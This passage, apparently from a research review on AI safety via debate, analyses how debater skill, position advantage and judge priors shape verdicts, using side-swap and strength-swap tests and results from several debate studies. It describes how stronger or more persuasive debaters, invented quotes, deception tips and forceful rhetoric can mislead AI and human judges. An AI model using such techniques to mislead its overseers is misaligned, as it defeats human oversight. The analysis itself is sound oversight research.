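When each judge sees only one debate, researchers can estimate the same kind of effect by regression. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* uses the equation above with a rhetorical treatment, such as jargon or padding, in place of the stronger debater. The treatment shifted the log-odds by 0.366 towards the side that used it, equivalent to 64 Elo points. Even with 369 judges, the 95% interval was wide, from about 22 to 105 points.

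The equation assumes that the treatment helps both sides equally, but the raw figures give some reason to doubt this. When neither side used the treatment, 70.8% of judges chose side A, whereas the fitted equation gives 61.0%. Side A's share was 66.9% when it used the treatment and 49.7% when side B did. The treatment seems to have helped side B but not side A, although only 72 people judged the untreated debates, so the discrepancy may be due to chance.

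### Where the model breaks

Being the stronger debater may also help more on one position than on the other. A side swap between two debaters cannot detect this, because one number for the difference in strength and one for the position's advantage can fit any two win rates exactly. Suppose S and W argue equally well against a smartphone ban, but S is better by 1 in log-odds at arguing for it. The ban could then win 82% of debates when S argues for it and 62% when W does, the same win rates as if S were better by 0.5 on both sides.

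Debates between copies of the same model can separate the two explanations. If *b* = 1 whoever is debating, the side arguing for the ban should win 73% of debates, whether both debaters are copies of S or both are copies of W. If S has an edge only when arguing for the ban, that side should win 82% of debates between copies of S and 62% of debates between copies of W.

Khan and colleagues found an uneven advantage of this kind. They fitted two ratings for each debater, one for defending the correct answer and one for defending the incorrect answer. The advantage of the correct answer was larger for debaters with higher overall ratings. In debates between copies of one model, the judge was also more accurate when the model was more persuasive. On their reading questions, then, *b* grew with the skill of the debaters, so measuring it with weak debaters would underestimate it for strong ones.

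Skill can also depend on the topic. Suppose S leads by 2 on economic questions and trails by 2 on ethical ones, and the positions are evenly matched. S and W will win twice equally often over the whole set, so skill will appear from the ratio to have no effect. Yet the flip rate will be 79%, far above that of a coin-tossing judge. Counting each topic separately would reveal the problem, if each topic has enough flips.

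The number *b* includes the judge's prior and can include the debaters' own leanings, so it isn't a measure of merit either. In their 2025 experiments, Carro and colleagues found models more persuasive when arguing for their prior beliefs than against them. If S and W both favour a ban, the case for the ban gets a boost in both debates, and that boost is counted as an effect of the position. If they disagree, the boosts cancel, because both argue for their own belief in one debate and against it in the other. Two debaters from the same developer may well share their leanings, so a third from another developer is a useful check.

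Both numbers also depend on the judge. Suppose one judge has *b* = 3 and *d* = 0.5, and a second responds half as strongly to everything, so that *b* = 1.5 and *d* = 0.25. The second judge has a flip rate of 30%, compared with 10% for the first, even though the debaters' skill affects the second judge less. Khan and colleagues found that stronger AI judges spread the debaters over a wider range of ratings. Their AI judges also gave a version of Claude 2.1 a rating of 79 and a version of GPT-3.5 a rating of −60, but human judges' results with the two were very similar. Pooling judges before calculating *d* would hide such differences, and the judges with the most flips would dominate the result.

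The test also requires that each question contribute one independent pair. If the judge reads every transcript in two orders and the experimenter counts the readings as separate pairs, 21 double wins against 7 become 42 against 14. The chance of such a split between equal debaters then appears to drop from 1 in 80 to about 1 in 4,000, although the experimenter has run no new debates. A shared feature of the question, such as unusually good evidence for a ban, is not a problem, because it helps the same position in both debates and becomes part of *b*.

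The model doesn't allow for ties, and the rule for breaking them can distort *b*. Cao and Zhao let the judge ask for more rounds, and if there was still no winner after five, the official answer won. This is fair to the debaters, since each defends the official answer once. But if the judge couldn't decide either debate, the results would look like a stable verdict for the official answer.

### Debates between people

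In competitive debating, too, raw win counts can't distinguish a strong side from strong debaters. In the debate.org data that Liu and colleagues used, the side against the motion won 63.1% of three-round debates, 55.1% of four-round debates and 62.1% of five-round debates. They suggest that this side often had the last word. But these win rates don't adjust for skill, so they could look the same if better debaters had tended to choose that side.

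Tournaments can balance the teams better, but they rarely hold enough debates on one motion to show whether it favours one side. Australs' *Motion Statistics* for a 2022 university tournament records 4 wins for the side in favour and 10 for the side against on a motion about strikes by university unions. A balanced motion would produce a split at least that uneven 18% of the time. The teams may even have expected the side in favour to have the advantage, since teams due to oppose the motion had vetoed it six times and teams due to support it only twice.

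A longer record could support a better analysis. According to the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, Craig Hennigan and Dillon Brouwer assembled a dataset covering twelve years of one-on-one college debates to look for side bias, overall and by topic. If the records identify the debaters, researchers could fit the model above, jointly estimating a strength for each debater and a *b* for each topic. Debaters who had argued both sides against many opponents would supply most of the information.

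Researchers have also tried to separate the content of arguments from their style. *Winning on the Merits* (Wang, Beauchamp and colleagues, 2017) analysed 118 public debates in which the audience voted before and after, and the side that gained more votes won. A program divided each transcript into topics and inferred whether each topic was strong or weak for each side. In a debate on the death penalty, for instance, the execution of innocent people was a strong topic for the abolitionists, regardless of how they phrased it.

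The program predicted 73.7% of winners when it used topic strength together with linguistic features, such as questions, pronouns and emotional words, and 66.1% when it used the linguistic features alone. The difference is nine debates out of 118, but human raters also favored the winners' topics. Three people who didn't know the results rated topics from 20 of the debates, and on average they called 44.4% of the winners' topics strong, against 30.1% of the losers'. Their agreement with one another was fairly low.

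This is evidence that content matters as well as delivery, but content depends on the speaker's skill in choosing topics as well as on the position. When winners changed the subject, they moved to one of their own strong topics 61.4% of the time, compared with 53.6% for losers. About a third of topics were strong for both sides, so much depended on which part of a topic a speaker brought up. Nobody reran the debates with the speakers exchanged, and the program inferred a topic's strength partly from the language speakers used about it. In a side swap, an argument that both S and W would find adds to the position's advantage, while one that only S would find adds to S's advantage.

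## Making one debater stronger than the other

A side swap tests a verdict against only the skill gap between S and W. A verdict that stays the same after the side swap might still change if W faced a much better opponent. With a strength swap, the experimenter can replace one debater with several others in turn and see how large a skill advantage it takes to change the verdict.

Researchers usually try to keep the debaters equal by having a model debate a copy of itself. Even copies can be unequal on a particular question, because only one of them may find the best evidence for its side. Khan and colleagues reviewed debates between copies in which a human judge had picked the wrong answer. The most common cause was that the debater with the right answer had argued weakly, usually by choosing poor quotes. A strength swap deliberately creates this kind of mismatch.

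### Ways to produce a gap

The most obvious way is to use two different models. The tournament Khan and colleagues ran to rank debaters included GPT-4-Turbo, Claude 2.1, Claude 1.3 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, all now old. But models from different developers also differ in knowledge, writing style and how readily they argue for an answer they would otherwise call wrong, so any of these could explain a change in the verdict.

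Best-of-N sampling can make one debater stronger than another that uses the same model. The debater writes N versions of each argument, and a separate preference model picks the one it rates most persuasive. Khan and colleagues used N up to 32. A higher N generally made a debater more persuasive, although for GPT-4-Turbo the gains stopped at about 16. In critique and refinement, another model writes several criticisms of a draft, the preference model picks the most helpful one, and the debater revises the draft. This also made debaters more persuasive, but less so than best-of-N.

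A third way to create a gap is to save copies of a model (checkpoints) as it improves during training and have them debate one another. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, had versions of Llama 3 8B debate themselves and rewarded each speech by how confident the judge was in the speaker's position. Successive checkpoints share most of their knowledge, so they should differ mostly in what they have learned about winning debates, which may include tricks that work only on the judge used in training.

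An experimenter can also give one debater more information or better tools. In the experiments of Khan and colleagues, both debaters had a tool that marked a quote as verified if it matched the story exactly. When the researchers took quotes away from both sides, judge accuracy fell, because a debater with the wrong answer could lie more easily. Taking quotes from only one debater would probably create a large gap between the two, but in evidence rather than skill. If one side of the smartphone debate can look up studies and the other can't, the judge has good reason to change the verdict, so the change would be weak evidence that the judge is swayed by skill.

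Prompts can also make one debater stronger. Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo both became markedly more persuasive when they could plan their arguments in a scratchpad hidden from the judge. They also earned higher ratings when Khan and colleagues asked for 200 or 300 words per argument instead of 100. The researchers attributed the second gain to the judge's preference for long arguments rather than to better debating.

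### Moving one debater up a ladder

Suppose the experimenter makes five debaters from one model by setting N to 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. On the smartphone question, the debater opposing a ban stays at N = 4 while the debater supporting it goes from N = 1 up to N = 16. Then the supporter stays at 4 and the opponent goes from 1 to 16. At each step the experimenter records how often the judge picks the ban, or what probability a model judge gives it, and plots this against the difference in strength between the debaters.

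In the log-odds model introduced for side swaps, a position's chance of winning depends on its own advantage *b* and on its debater's lead. If *g* is the lead of the debater arguing for A over the debater arguing for B, then

log-odds that A wins = *b* + *g*.

The table shows how often A would win for three values of *b*.

| Lead of A's debater (*g*) | *b* = 0 | *b* = 1 | *b* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
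| −2 | 12% | 27% | 73% |
| −1 | 27% | 50% | 88% |
| 0 | 50% | 73% | 95% |
| 1 | 73% | 88% | 98% |
| 2 | 88% | 95% | 99% |

The debate becomes a toss-up when *g* = −*b*, meaning that B's debater is stronger by exactly as much as A is easier to argue. If *b* is 1, this takes a lead of about 174 Elo points for B's debater. If *b* is 3, it takes about 521. The required lead is easier to interpret than a flip rate because the experimenter can compare it with actual gaps between models. A verdict that only a 500-point gap could overturn is fairly safe when two copies of the same model debate, but one that a 50-point gap could overturn is not.

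Debates between equally strong debaters serve as the control, as they can for a side swap, but this test uses them at every level of the ladder. If the side supporting the ban wins 60% of these debates at the bottom of the ladder and 80% at the top, *b* has grown with skill. An experimenter who changed only the strength of the ban's supporter would mistake part of that growth for the effect of the gap between the debaters.

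Five strength levels for each position give 25 possible pairings. The two climbs and the equal pairs together use 13 of them, so a test on 100 questions takes 1,300 debates instead of 2,500. As with a side swap, the test must also repeat some debates unchanged to measure noise.

### Measuring strength without relying on the judge

If an experimenter ranks debaters by how often they win with one judge, then higher-ranked debaters win more often with that judge by definition. The ranking can still show how large the effect of skill is compared with the effect of position. But it can't show that the "stronger" debaters argue better in any other sense, since a judge that favors confident language would have ranked the most confident debaters highest.

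Best-of-N has this problem when the preference model resembles the judge. Khan and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo for both. When Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo judged the same debates, Claude 2.1 with best-of-16 fell from fourth place among the 20 debaters to seventh and eighth. The researchers think this is probably because GPT-4-Turbo had been selecting arguments that it would also rate highly as judge. Versions of GPT-4-Turbo still took the first three places whichever model judged.

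One remedy is to rate the debaters with a different judge and on different questions from those in the test. Another is to use outside ratings, as *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) did with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the replies of two anonymous models. Those ratings don't depend on the experiment's judge, but they measure general ability, and an able model may not be an especially good debater. The simplest option is to plot the verdict against N or the number of training steps, neither of which depends on a judge.

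Concessions are another problem. Khan and colleagues found that models often gave up when they had to defend the wrong answer, even when the prompt told them not to. Conceding raises judge accuracy because it reveals the right answer. When the researchers gave the debater with the wrong answer its own tips on deception, accuracy went up, usually because the debater admitted it was defending the wrong answer. They settled on the same prompt for both debaters and had each restate its assigned answer before starting. They also chose between prompts by persuasiveness rather than accuracy, since a debater that concedes loses.

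If weak debaters concede more often than strong ones, increasing a debater's strength changes how often it concedes as well as how well it argues. An experimenter should count the concessions at each strength level and check whether the curve changes when those debates are excluded. The same check is worth making on policy questions, where a model may hedge when arguing for a position that conflicts with its usual answers.

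Another problem with building a ladder from different developers' models is that judges may favour models from their own family. Kenton and colleagues (2024) noticed that two Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5 lower than its abilities would suggest, and they suspected this kind of preference. In a smaller replication with four judges and seven debaters, the GPT-3.5 judge sided most often with the GPT-3.5 debater, and the Llama 2 7B judge sided most often with Llama 2 13B.

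Khan and colleagues saw no clear sign that judges prefer debaters from their own model family, and one match showed the opposite. When GPT-4-Turbo debated Claude 2.1, both with best-of-16, GPT-4-Turbo won 53.5% of the verdicts when it was also the judge and 56.9% when Claude was. Because the evidence is mixed, a ladder made from a single model is safer. If that isn't possible, the experimenter can use judges from at least two families and report each family's verdicts separately.

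### When both debaters get stronger

Most experiments on debater strength have measured judge accuracy only in debates between equals. The main one is the tournament run by Khan and colleagues, which used questions from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset, about science-fiction stories with a median length of about 7,000 tokens (short words or parts of words). Each question offered the right answer and the most tempting wrong one. The researchers made 20 debaters from the four models by varying best-of-N sampling and critique-and-refinement. Each debater played four matches over 291 questions, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge.

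Let *E*<sup>C</sup> be a debater's rating for defending the correct answer and *E*<sup>I</sup> its rating for defending the incorrect one. If debater 1 has the correct answer and debater 2 the incorrect one, debater 1 wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10<sup>(*E*<sub>2</sub><sup>I</sup> − *E*<sub>1</sub><sup>C</sup>)/400</sup>).

When a model debates a copy of itself, both ratings in the formula are that model's, and the result is the judge's accuracy. The 76% accuracy that AI judges reached with the best debaters corresponds to an advantage of about 200 points for the correct answer. If the same advantage held between unequal debaters, an opponent rated 200 points higher overall would cancel it.

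As the debaters became more persuasive, the correct answer's advantage grew and verdicts on debates between copies of the same debater became more accurate. Accuracy, measured on a separate set of 400 questions, rose even when the judge and the preference model were different models, so GPT-4-Turbo approving its own selections cannot fully explain the result. For consultants, who have no opponent, selecting for persuasiveness instead helped those defending wrong answers more than those defending right ones, and accuracy fell.

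Quotes probably explain part of the result. Stronger debaters used more quotes that matched the story, and weaker ones were more likely to make quotes up. A skilful debater can find better passages to support the right answer, but there may be few passages that support the wrong one. Khan and colleagues point out that without verified quotes, a debater could invent a version of the story in which its answer was correct.

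Kenton and colleagues tested whether the pattern extends to other tasks. Their five debaters were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0, Gemini Pro 1.5 and a best-of-4 version of Gemini Pro 1.5. They fitted the debaters' ratings to 512 one-round debates, sampled equally from the study's datasets. On tasks where the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, the advantage of the correct answer seemed to grow slightly with debater skill, and stronger debaters led to more accurate verdicts. On tasks such as mathematics and logic, the advantage showed no clear trend, and neither ratings nor accuracy differed much between debaters. Best-of-4 raised the rating of Gemini Pro 1.5 without significantly raising judge accuracy.

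The smaller replication used 100 grade-school mathematics questions, each with a generated wrong answer and a false proof of it. The judge could see everything the debaters could, but differed from them in reasoning ability. This replication also found no link between persuasiveness and accuracy. The link therefore seems to depend on the debaters having information that the judge needs. On many policy questions, a judge may lack some of the evidence and also struggle to weigh what it has.

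Training gives similar results on reading questions. Arnesen and colleagues, who also used QuALITY, trained a debater to win and found that judge accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. An earlier attempt at training debaters had not produced a significant increase. Training a consultant to win did not produce a similar gain.

In early 2026, Elasky and Nakasako tried a milder form of optimisation in which each participant picked the best of four speeches. They used harder problems, and participants chose their own answers. On the ARC-AGI visual puzzles, this raised accuracy by 2.8 to 7.5 points for verdicts on debates between copies of GPT-5-mini, but by little or nothing for consultancy. On coding problems, where the models were already mostly right, two of the four comparisons slightly favoured consultancy and the other two showed no significant difference.

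Their results also show that two able debaters can mislead a judge together. On coding problems where both participants had the wrong solution, the judge, GPT-5-nano, was right 62% of the time after reading two separate consultants and 11% of the time after reading a debate. Elasky and Nakasako think the judge saw two confident debaters answering each other's objections and concluded that one of them had to be right. Making the debaters equally strong does not prevent this error, and exchanging them would not either.

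All these accuracy figures come from evenly matched debates, so they show what happens when both debaters improve, but not when only one does. Khan and colleagues could have found that accuracy rises with the skill of evenly matched debaters even if the stronger debater won every mismatched debate. Their tournament results suggest that the stronger debater often did win when the gap in skill was large.

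### When only one debater gets stronger

Khan and colleagues published the win rate for each of the tournament's 40 matches. Their method averages each win rate over both assignments of the answers. They didn't publish judge accuracy separately for debates where the stronger debater was right and where it was wrong, but the difference between the two can be calculated from the win rate.

Let *a*<sub>right</sub> be the judge's accuracy when the stronger debater has the correct answer, and *a*<sub>wrong</sub> its accuracy when the stronger debater has the incorrect one. In the first case the stronger debater wins whenever the judge is right, and in the second whenever the judge is wrong. Its average win rate is therefore

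*w* = ½ (*a*<sub>right</sub> + 1 − *a*<sub>wrong</sub>),

which gives

*a*<sub>right</sub> − *a*<sub>wrong</sub> = 2*w* − 1.

Since *a*<sub>right</sub> can't exceed 100%, the win rate also sets a maximum for *a*<sub>wrong</sub>. The table shows this maximum for six of the matches, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge.

| Stronger debater | Weaker debater | Win rate of the stronger | Drop in accuracy when the stronger was wrong | Highest possible accuracy when the stronger was wrong |
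|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.1, 16 critiques | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 86.5% | 73 points | 27% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, best-of-4, 8 critiques | GPT-3.5-Turbo, best-of-2 | 82.9% | 66 points | 34% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, best-of-32 | GPT-3.5-Turbo, best-of-8 | 81.9% | 64 points | 36% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, best-of-16 | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 77.4% | 55 points | 45% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, best-of-16 | Claude 2.1, best-of-16 | 53.5% | 7 points | 93% |
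| GPT-4-Turbo, best-of-16 | GPT-4-Turbo, best-of-32 | 50.5% | 1 point | 99% |

In the first match, the judge was right at most 27% of the time when Claude 2.1 had the wrong answer, far below the 50% expected from guessing. Averaged over both assignments, accuracy in that match can't have been above 63.5%, and exchanging the debaters must have changed at least 73% of the verdicts. The same judge was right about 76% of the time in debates between two copies of a strong model, although on different questions.

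The fourth match is perhaps the most informative, because both debaters were GPT-3.5-Turbo. The judge's accuracy differed by 55 points depending on which side used the best of 16 drafts. Part of this gap may have arisen because GPT-4-Turbo, as judge, favored arguments it had selected itself. But the gap was still 46 points when Claude 2.1 judged the same debates and 29 when GPT-3.5-Turbo did.

Most matches were much closer than these. With GPT-4-Turbo judging, the drop was 14 points or less in half of the 40 matches, partly because the tournament tended to pair debaters with similar records. The average drop was 19 points with GPT-4-Turbo, 15 with Claude 2.1 and 10 with GPT-3.5-Turbo. GPT-4-Turbo was also the most accurate of the three judges in debates between equals. A judge that is better at recognising good arguments will reward them more on either side, so improving the judge may make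 a mismatch between debaters more harmful.

These figures can be read more charitably, because the researchers told the judge to ignore unverified quotes and weak debaters often supplied them. A judge who rejects a correct answer because its only support is an invented quote is following instructions. It is also generally reasonable to side with the stronger debater. Kenton and colleagues found that the answer Gemini Pro 1.5 would have chosen for itself was right on 88% of questions with a text, 84% of text-only questions without one and 71% of questions with images. An experimenter who assigns the answers deliberately breaks this link between strength and correctness, and in a debate about school policy nobody knows how strong the link was.

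In *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Agarwal and Khanna, 2025), the difference in strength between the debaters came only from their instructions. One small open-weight model played every role in each run, and the researchers repeated the experiment with five models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. One debater explained the right answer to a question from TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, in a neutral tone. The other argued forcefully and emotionally for a wrong answer and had to avoid any hint of doubt. Each debater spoke once, and then the judge picked an answer and stated its confidence.

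The simplest measure of the damage is the share of questions on which the judge picks the falsehood. Agarwal and Khanna also weight each verdict by the judge's confidence *c*<sub>i</sub>:

confidence-weighted override rate = (sum of *c*<sub>i</sub> over wrong verdicts) / (sum of *c*<sub>i</sub> over all verdicts).

Suppose a judge answers ten questions, getting three wrong with a confidence of 0.9 each and seven right with a confidence of 0.5 each. Its error rate is 30%, but weighting each answer by confidence raises the rate to 44%. The same weighting would be useful in a strength swap, because a reversed verdict is more worrying when the judge was confident than when it was nearly undecided.

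Most of the models were least vulnerable when arguments were limited to 90 to 120 words. Several were misled more often, or more confidently, on ordinary questions than on ones written to trick them. These results show that small models can be persuaded to accept false answers, but not how much the forceful style contributed, because the persuasive prompt always went with the wrong answer and the neutral prompt with the right one. The results could look the same if the judge already believed the misconception. Running the debates with the prompts swapped, and again with both speakers neutral, would settle how much the style mattered.

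### Gaps between the debaters and the judge

Some experiments described as tests of unequal strength vary the judge's strength relative to the debaters' but keep the debaters equal to each other. They are easy to confuse with experiments that make one debater stronger, because both kinds report results as rating gaps. Engels and colleagues, for example, treat a debate as a contest that the judge wins by picking the right answer and the debaters win otherwise. They gave each model one rating as a judge and another as a debater, and compared both with its Chatbot Arena rating.

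On TruthfulQA, models with more general ability were better judges, but they were no better at getting judges to pick wrong answers. Two of the other three datasets gave similar results, and on the last, neither skill changed much with general ability. This fits a case where two equal debaters improve together, since each can expose more of the other's mistakes. It doesn't imply that a judge could resist a strong debater facing a weak one.

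Engels and colleagues also estimate how well a judge would do against debaters 400 points above it if models of intermediate strength could be placed between them, each overseeing the next. They get 51.7%, while guessing would give 50%. But the models they used spanned only about 270 points and each dataset supplied just 20 questions, so the estimate extrapolates a long way from limited data.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* examines the gap between judge and critic more closely. One model proposed an answer, a second copy agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which gives correct and incorrect answers equal weight, so a judge gains little by approving everything. In the three model pairings where debate helped, it raised this score by 14 to 16 points over consultancy. With a simpler judge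 prompt, one of these gains fell from 14 points to 7.

With Qwen3.5-122B in both debating roles, the researchers replaced the original judge, Qwen3.5-35B, with Qwen3.5-122B and had it read the same transcripts. The score with consultancy rose from 0.69 to 0.81, while the score with debate stayed at about 0.84. Debate's advantage shrank to 3 points because the stronger judge could find most of the errors without a critic.

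In one of the two pairings where debate had no effect, the judge was gpt-oss-20B. Reviewers found, in a sample of its correct verdicts, that it had worked through the problem itself in 82% of them after consultancy but only 31% after debate, when it mostly summarised the two speakers instead. Such a judge would be a poor choice for a strength swap on policy questions, because it would have little to judge by except the quality of the speeches. But the proposer and critic were always equally strong, so the experiment can't show how far a stronger proposer could have misled it.

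The best number of rounds for a debate also depends on the judge's strength. In Kenton and colleagues' 2026 training experiments, a weakened judge did better when the model that had written the solution could reply to the critic. With that reply, the trained model was nearly as accurate as it was with the normal judge and no reply. But Khan and colleagues found that GPT-3.5-Turbo became a significantly worse judge when debates ran beyond two rounds, while GPT-4-Turbo stayed about as accurate. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, rebuttals made no measurable difference. A strength swap should therefore use the same number of rounds at every level of the ladder. Repeating a few levels with fewer rounds would show whether the tipping point depends on debate length.

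## When the judge already favours one position

A judge that ignores the debate and votes for the position it already favoured will pass every swap test, because its verdict stays the same when the debaters swap sides, when a stronger debater replaces one of them, and when the arguments appear in a different order.

A prior can also stabilise the verdicts of a judge who does weigh the arguments. In the log-odds model, position A's advantage *b* has at least two parts:

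*b* = *r* + *m*,

where *r* is the judge's leaning towards A before the debate and *m* is what the arguments on both sides add, whichever debater makes them. With a skill gap of *d* = 0.5, the flip rate was 53% when *b* was 0 and 10% when *b* was 3. A stronger prior could account for that whole drop. It could also make a verdict look safe in a strength swap. With *r* = 3 and evenly balanced arguments, B's debater would need a lead of about 521 Elo points to make the debate a toss-up. Neither kind of swap changes *r* or *m*, so the results look the same whichever of the two is large.

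Language models do favour particular positions on questions that divide people. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) compiled ten sets of these questions, from moral dilemmas to whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music, and tested five models that could always answer "debatable" or declare a tie. The models were often neutral when they answered directly, but much less so when they had to compare two written answers. As judges, they tended to save the greater number in moral dilemmas, to say "no" where scientific results were mixed, and to follow constitutional precedent in American political disputes, all rules that would largely settle a question before either debater began.

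Radharapu and colleagues also varied which models debated and found that each judge's share of ties barely changed. They take this to mean that judges keep their initial stance whoever is debating. But a judge could declare ties in a fifth of debates with every pair of debaters and still pick different winners in the rest. Testing their explanation requires having the debaters argue both sides and recording which position wins each time.

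### Moral questions with 24 verdicts each

Carro and colleagues came closest to this in their 2025 experiments. They collected 250 moral scenarios and 50 contested questions of opinion, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. The debaters were OpenAI's o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The researchers asked each model for its own view five times and then again in different words. They dropped every question on which any model's answer changed with the wording, which left 145.

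The judge was a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, with instructions to stay objective. The researchers measured how often it picked the same position across all the debates on a question. Their scores run from 50% to 100%, so they appear to be the share of verdicts that went to whichever position won more often. Even a fair coin would score above 50% on that measure, because one side usually gets more tosses by chance. For an even number of verdicts *n*, the coin's expected score is

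½ + *C*(*n*, *n*/2) / 2<sup>*n* + 1</sup>,

where *C*(*n*, *n*/2) is the number of ways to choose half of the *n* verdicts.

| Protocol | Verdicts per question | Average agreement | Fair coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous debate | 24 | 84.5% | 58% |
| Sequential debate | 12 | 85.9% | 61% |
| Consultancy | 8 | 77.7% | 64% |

Haiku was far more consistent than chance in both kinds of debate. In the simultaneous debates, a judge who always sided with the more skilful debater would have scored only 50%, since each debater argued both positions equally often. The sequential figure is harder to interpret because some reruns kept the same sides and changed only who spoke first. The second speaker also had a large advantage in the sequential debates, winning well over half of them in five of the six pairings.

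In consultancy, a judge who always believed the consultant would also have scored 50%. The 77.7% implies that consultants arguing for the less favoured position persuaded Haiku at most 45% of the time. Haiku was still less consistent than in the debates, perhaps because nobody argued against the consultant.

Carro and colleagues conclude that the judge's prior beliefs played a substantial role. That is plausible, but they never asked Haiku for its view before the debates. Some of the scenarios were one-sided. One asks whether a courtroom judge should take a large bribe to let a defendant go, and another whether a personal trainer should claim qualifications they don't have. Dropping the questions on which models' answers varied probably raised the share of such scenarios. Even a judge with no prior might have given consistent verdicts on them, because one side had much better arguments.

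Haiku also did not simply vote for the position it already favoured. The 24 verdicts from the simultaneous debates were not unanimous on any of the 145 questions. Random variation in Haiku's answers might explain an occasional dissenting verdict, but the debaters clearly mattered too. In balanced contests, o3 won 80% of the time against Gemini, 69% against GPT-4o and 61% against Claude, or just over 70% overall. Part of this may be due to the prompt, which asked Haiku to decide both which debater was more convincing and which stance was right.

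These win rates limit how consistent the verdicts can have been. If the same position had won every debate on a question, o3 would have won half of its debates on it. Each percentage point above half requires at least one percentage point of verdicts for the less favoured position. Average agreement in the debates against Gemini therefore can't have exceeded 70%. The same calculation for all six pairings gives an average ceiling of about 86%, just above the observed 84.5%.

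If the win rates count every verdict, Haiku nearly always sided with the stronger debater when it ruled against the position it usually favoured. This is hard to reconcile with the researchers' comment that the debaters' identity had only a minimal effect. The same set of verdicts can show both a strong overall preference for one position and a large effect of debater skill.

The published figures don't show how many verdicts survived a side swap. Carro and colleagues report 185 decisive results from simultaneous debates, after removing ties. Six pairings on 145 questions would make 870 side swaps. If every tie meant that the same position had won twice, about four in five verdicts would have been stable. But a tie can also occur when the judge follows the order of the arguments in both debates. The published win rates also require at least 247 decisive results if ties count as half a win,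 so the win rates and the count of 185 must follow different counting rules.

The agreement score limits how often one debater can have won all four verdicts in a side swap. Each time that happens, two of the verdicts go to the less favoured position. Only 15.5% of all verdicts went to that position, so these clean reversals can have made up at most 31% of the swaps.

The experiment's best-known finding is that models are more persuasive when they argue for what they believe. The judge's prior may also explain part of this effect. Haiku, the judge, may have shared many of the debaters' views, so debaters arguing for their own beliefs would often have been arguing for the judge's too.

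A separate comparison gives some support to this explanation. GPT-5-chat compared pairs of arguments, one for and one against the belief of the model that wrote both, without knowing which was which. It rated the arguments against the model's belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported. If these better arguments lost more often, something other than their quality was influencing the verdicts. However, GPT-5-chat saw only individual arguments and may apply different standards from Haiku. Debates on questions where the judge disagrees with both debaters would be a better test.

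### Judges who start on opposite sides

Experimenters can measure the effect of a prior by giving the same debates to judges with opposite leanings. Suppose the log-odds that A wins are *m* with a neutral judge, *m* + *r* with judges who lean towards A, and *m* − *r* with judges who lean equally far away from A. Half the sum of the last two values is *m*, and half their difference is *r*. This is the same calculation as in a side swap, with the judge's leaning in place of the debater's skill.

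Carro and colleagues compared judges this way in their 2026 experiments. They first asked participants a general question about a technology, such as whether anyone had built aircraft that could fly faster than sound. They put those who answered correctly in a "grounded" group and those who answered incorrectly in an "erroneous" group. Participants then chose between two statements on a narrower point, such as American policy on supersonic flights in the 1970s, read a debate about the statements, and chose again.

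For model judges, the researchers wrote the correct or incorrect general belief into the instructions. The table gives results for people and Claude Sonnet 4. The last two columns are shares of all judgements in the row.

| Judges | Correct before | Correct after | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, grounded | 62% | 70% | 13% | 4% |
| People, erroneous | 20% | 44% | 29% | 4% |
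| Claude Sonnet 4, grounded | 91% | 93% | 6% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, erroneous | 13% | 8% | 7% | 12% |

Of the 92 people, 19 switched from the wrong answer to the right one and four switched from right to wrong. The two groups also moved closer together, with half the log-odds difference between them falling from 0.93 to 0.54 when the correct answer is taken as position A. People's initial beliefs therefore mattered less after the debate, but they still mattered, since 35 of the 54 people who began with the wrong answer kept it.

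Consultancy changed more minds than debate did, 34 out of 80, but 16 of those people went from wrong to right and 18 from right to wrong. Average confidence still rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale. A judge that often changes its mind is paying attention to what it reads, but may not be judging more accurately.

With Claude as the judge, the grounded and erroneous groups moved apart, and half their log-odds difference rose from 2.13 to 2.54. The changes in this version of the test were small enough to be due to chance. They were larger when the researchers asked afterwards about a different point on the same technology, with grounded judges gaining 7.6 percentage points and erroneous judges losing 9.1. Debate thus seems to have reinforced whichever belief Claude started with.

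A judge that already favours one position could easily produce a false pass. After the debates, the grounded version of Claude picked the correct statement 93% of the time, while the erroneous version picked it 8% of the time. The two versions read the same transcripts but must have disagreed on at least about 85% of the debates. Either version alone might have looked very stable in a side swap.

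Other models responded differently. With an erroneous belief, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 17% to 6%, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 4% to 20%. An assigned belief is also not quite the same as a real one. The instructions told judges to answer from the assigned perspective and to revise it if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that a judge that kept the belief may just have been following the first instruction.

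In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited judges who already held mainstream or sceptical views to assess factual claims about COVID-19 and climate change. On COVID-19 claims, mainstream judges were 15.2 percentage points more accurate with debate than with consultancy, and sceptics were 4.7 points more accurate.

After debate, the two groups were about equally accurate. The odds of a correct answer were 1.10 times as high for mainstream judges as for sceptics (95% interval 0.71 to 1.71). After consultancy, the ratio was 0.70 (0.42 to 1.10). This fits the idea that debate reduces the influence of prior beliefs, but the difference between the two ratios could be due to chance. Equal accuracy also doesn't mean the groups agreed, because they could have been wrong about different claims.

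Both experiments needed an answer key to show that a change of mind was an improvement. Carro and colleagues chose factual questions for this reason, noting that a change on a subjective question does not necessarily mean better judgement. Without a key, an experimenter can still test whether a verdict depends on the judge's prior, but not whether the judge was right to keep or abandon that prior.

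### Checking whether the debate mattered

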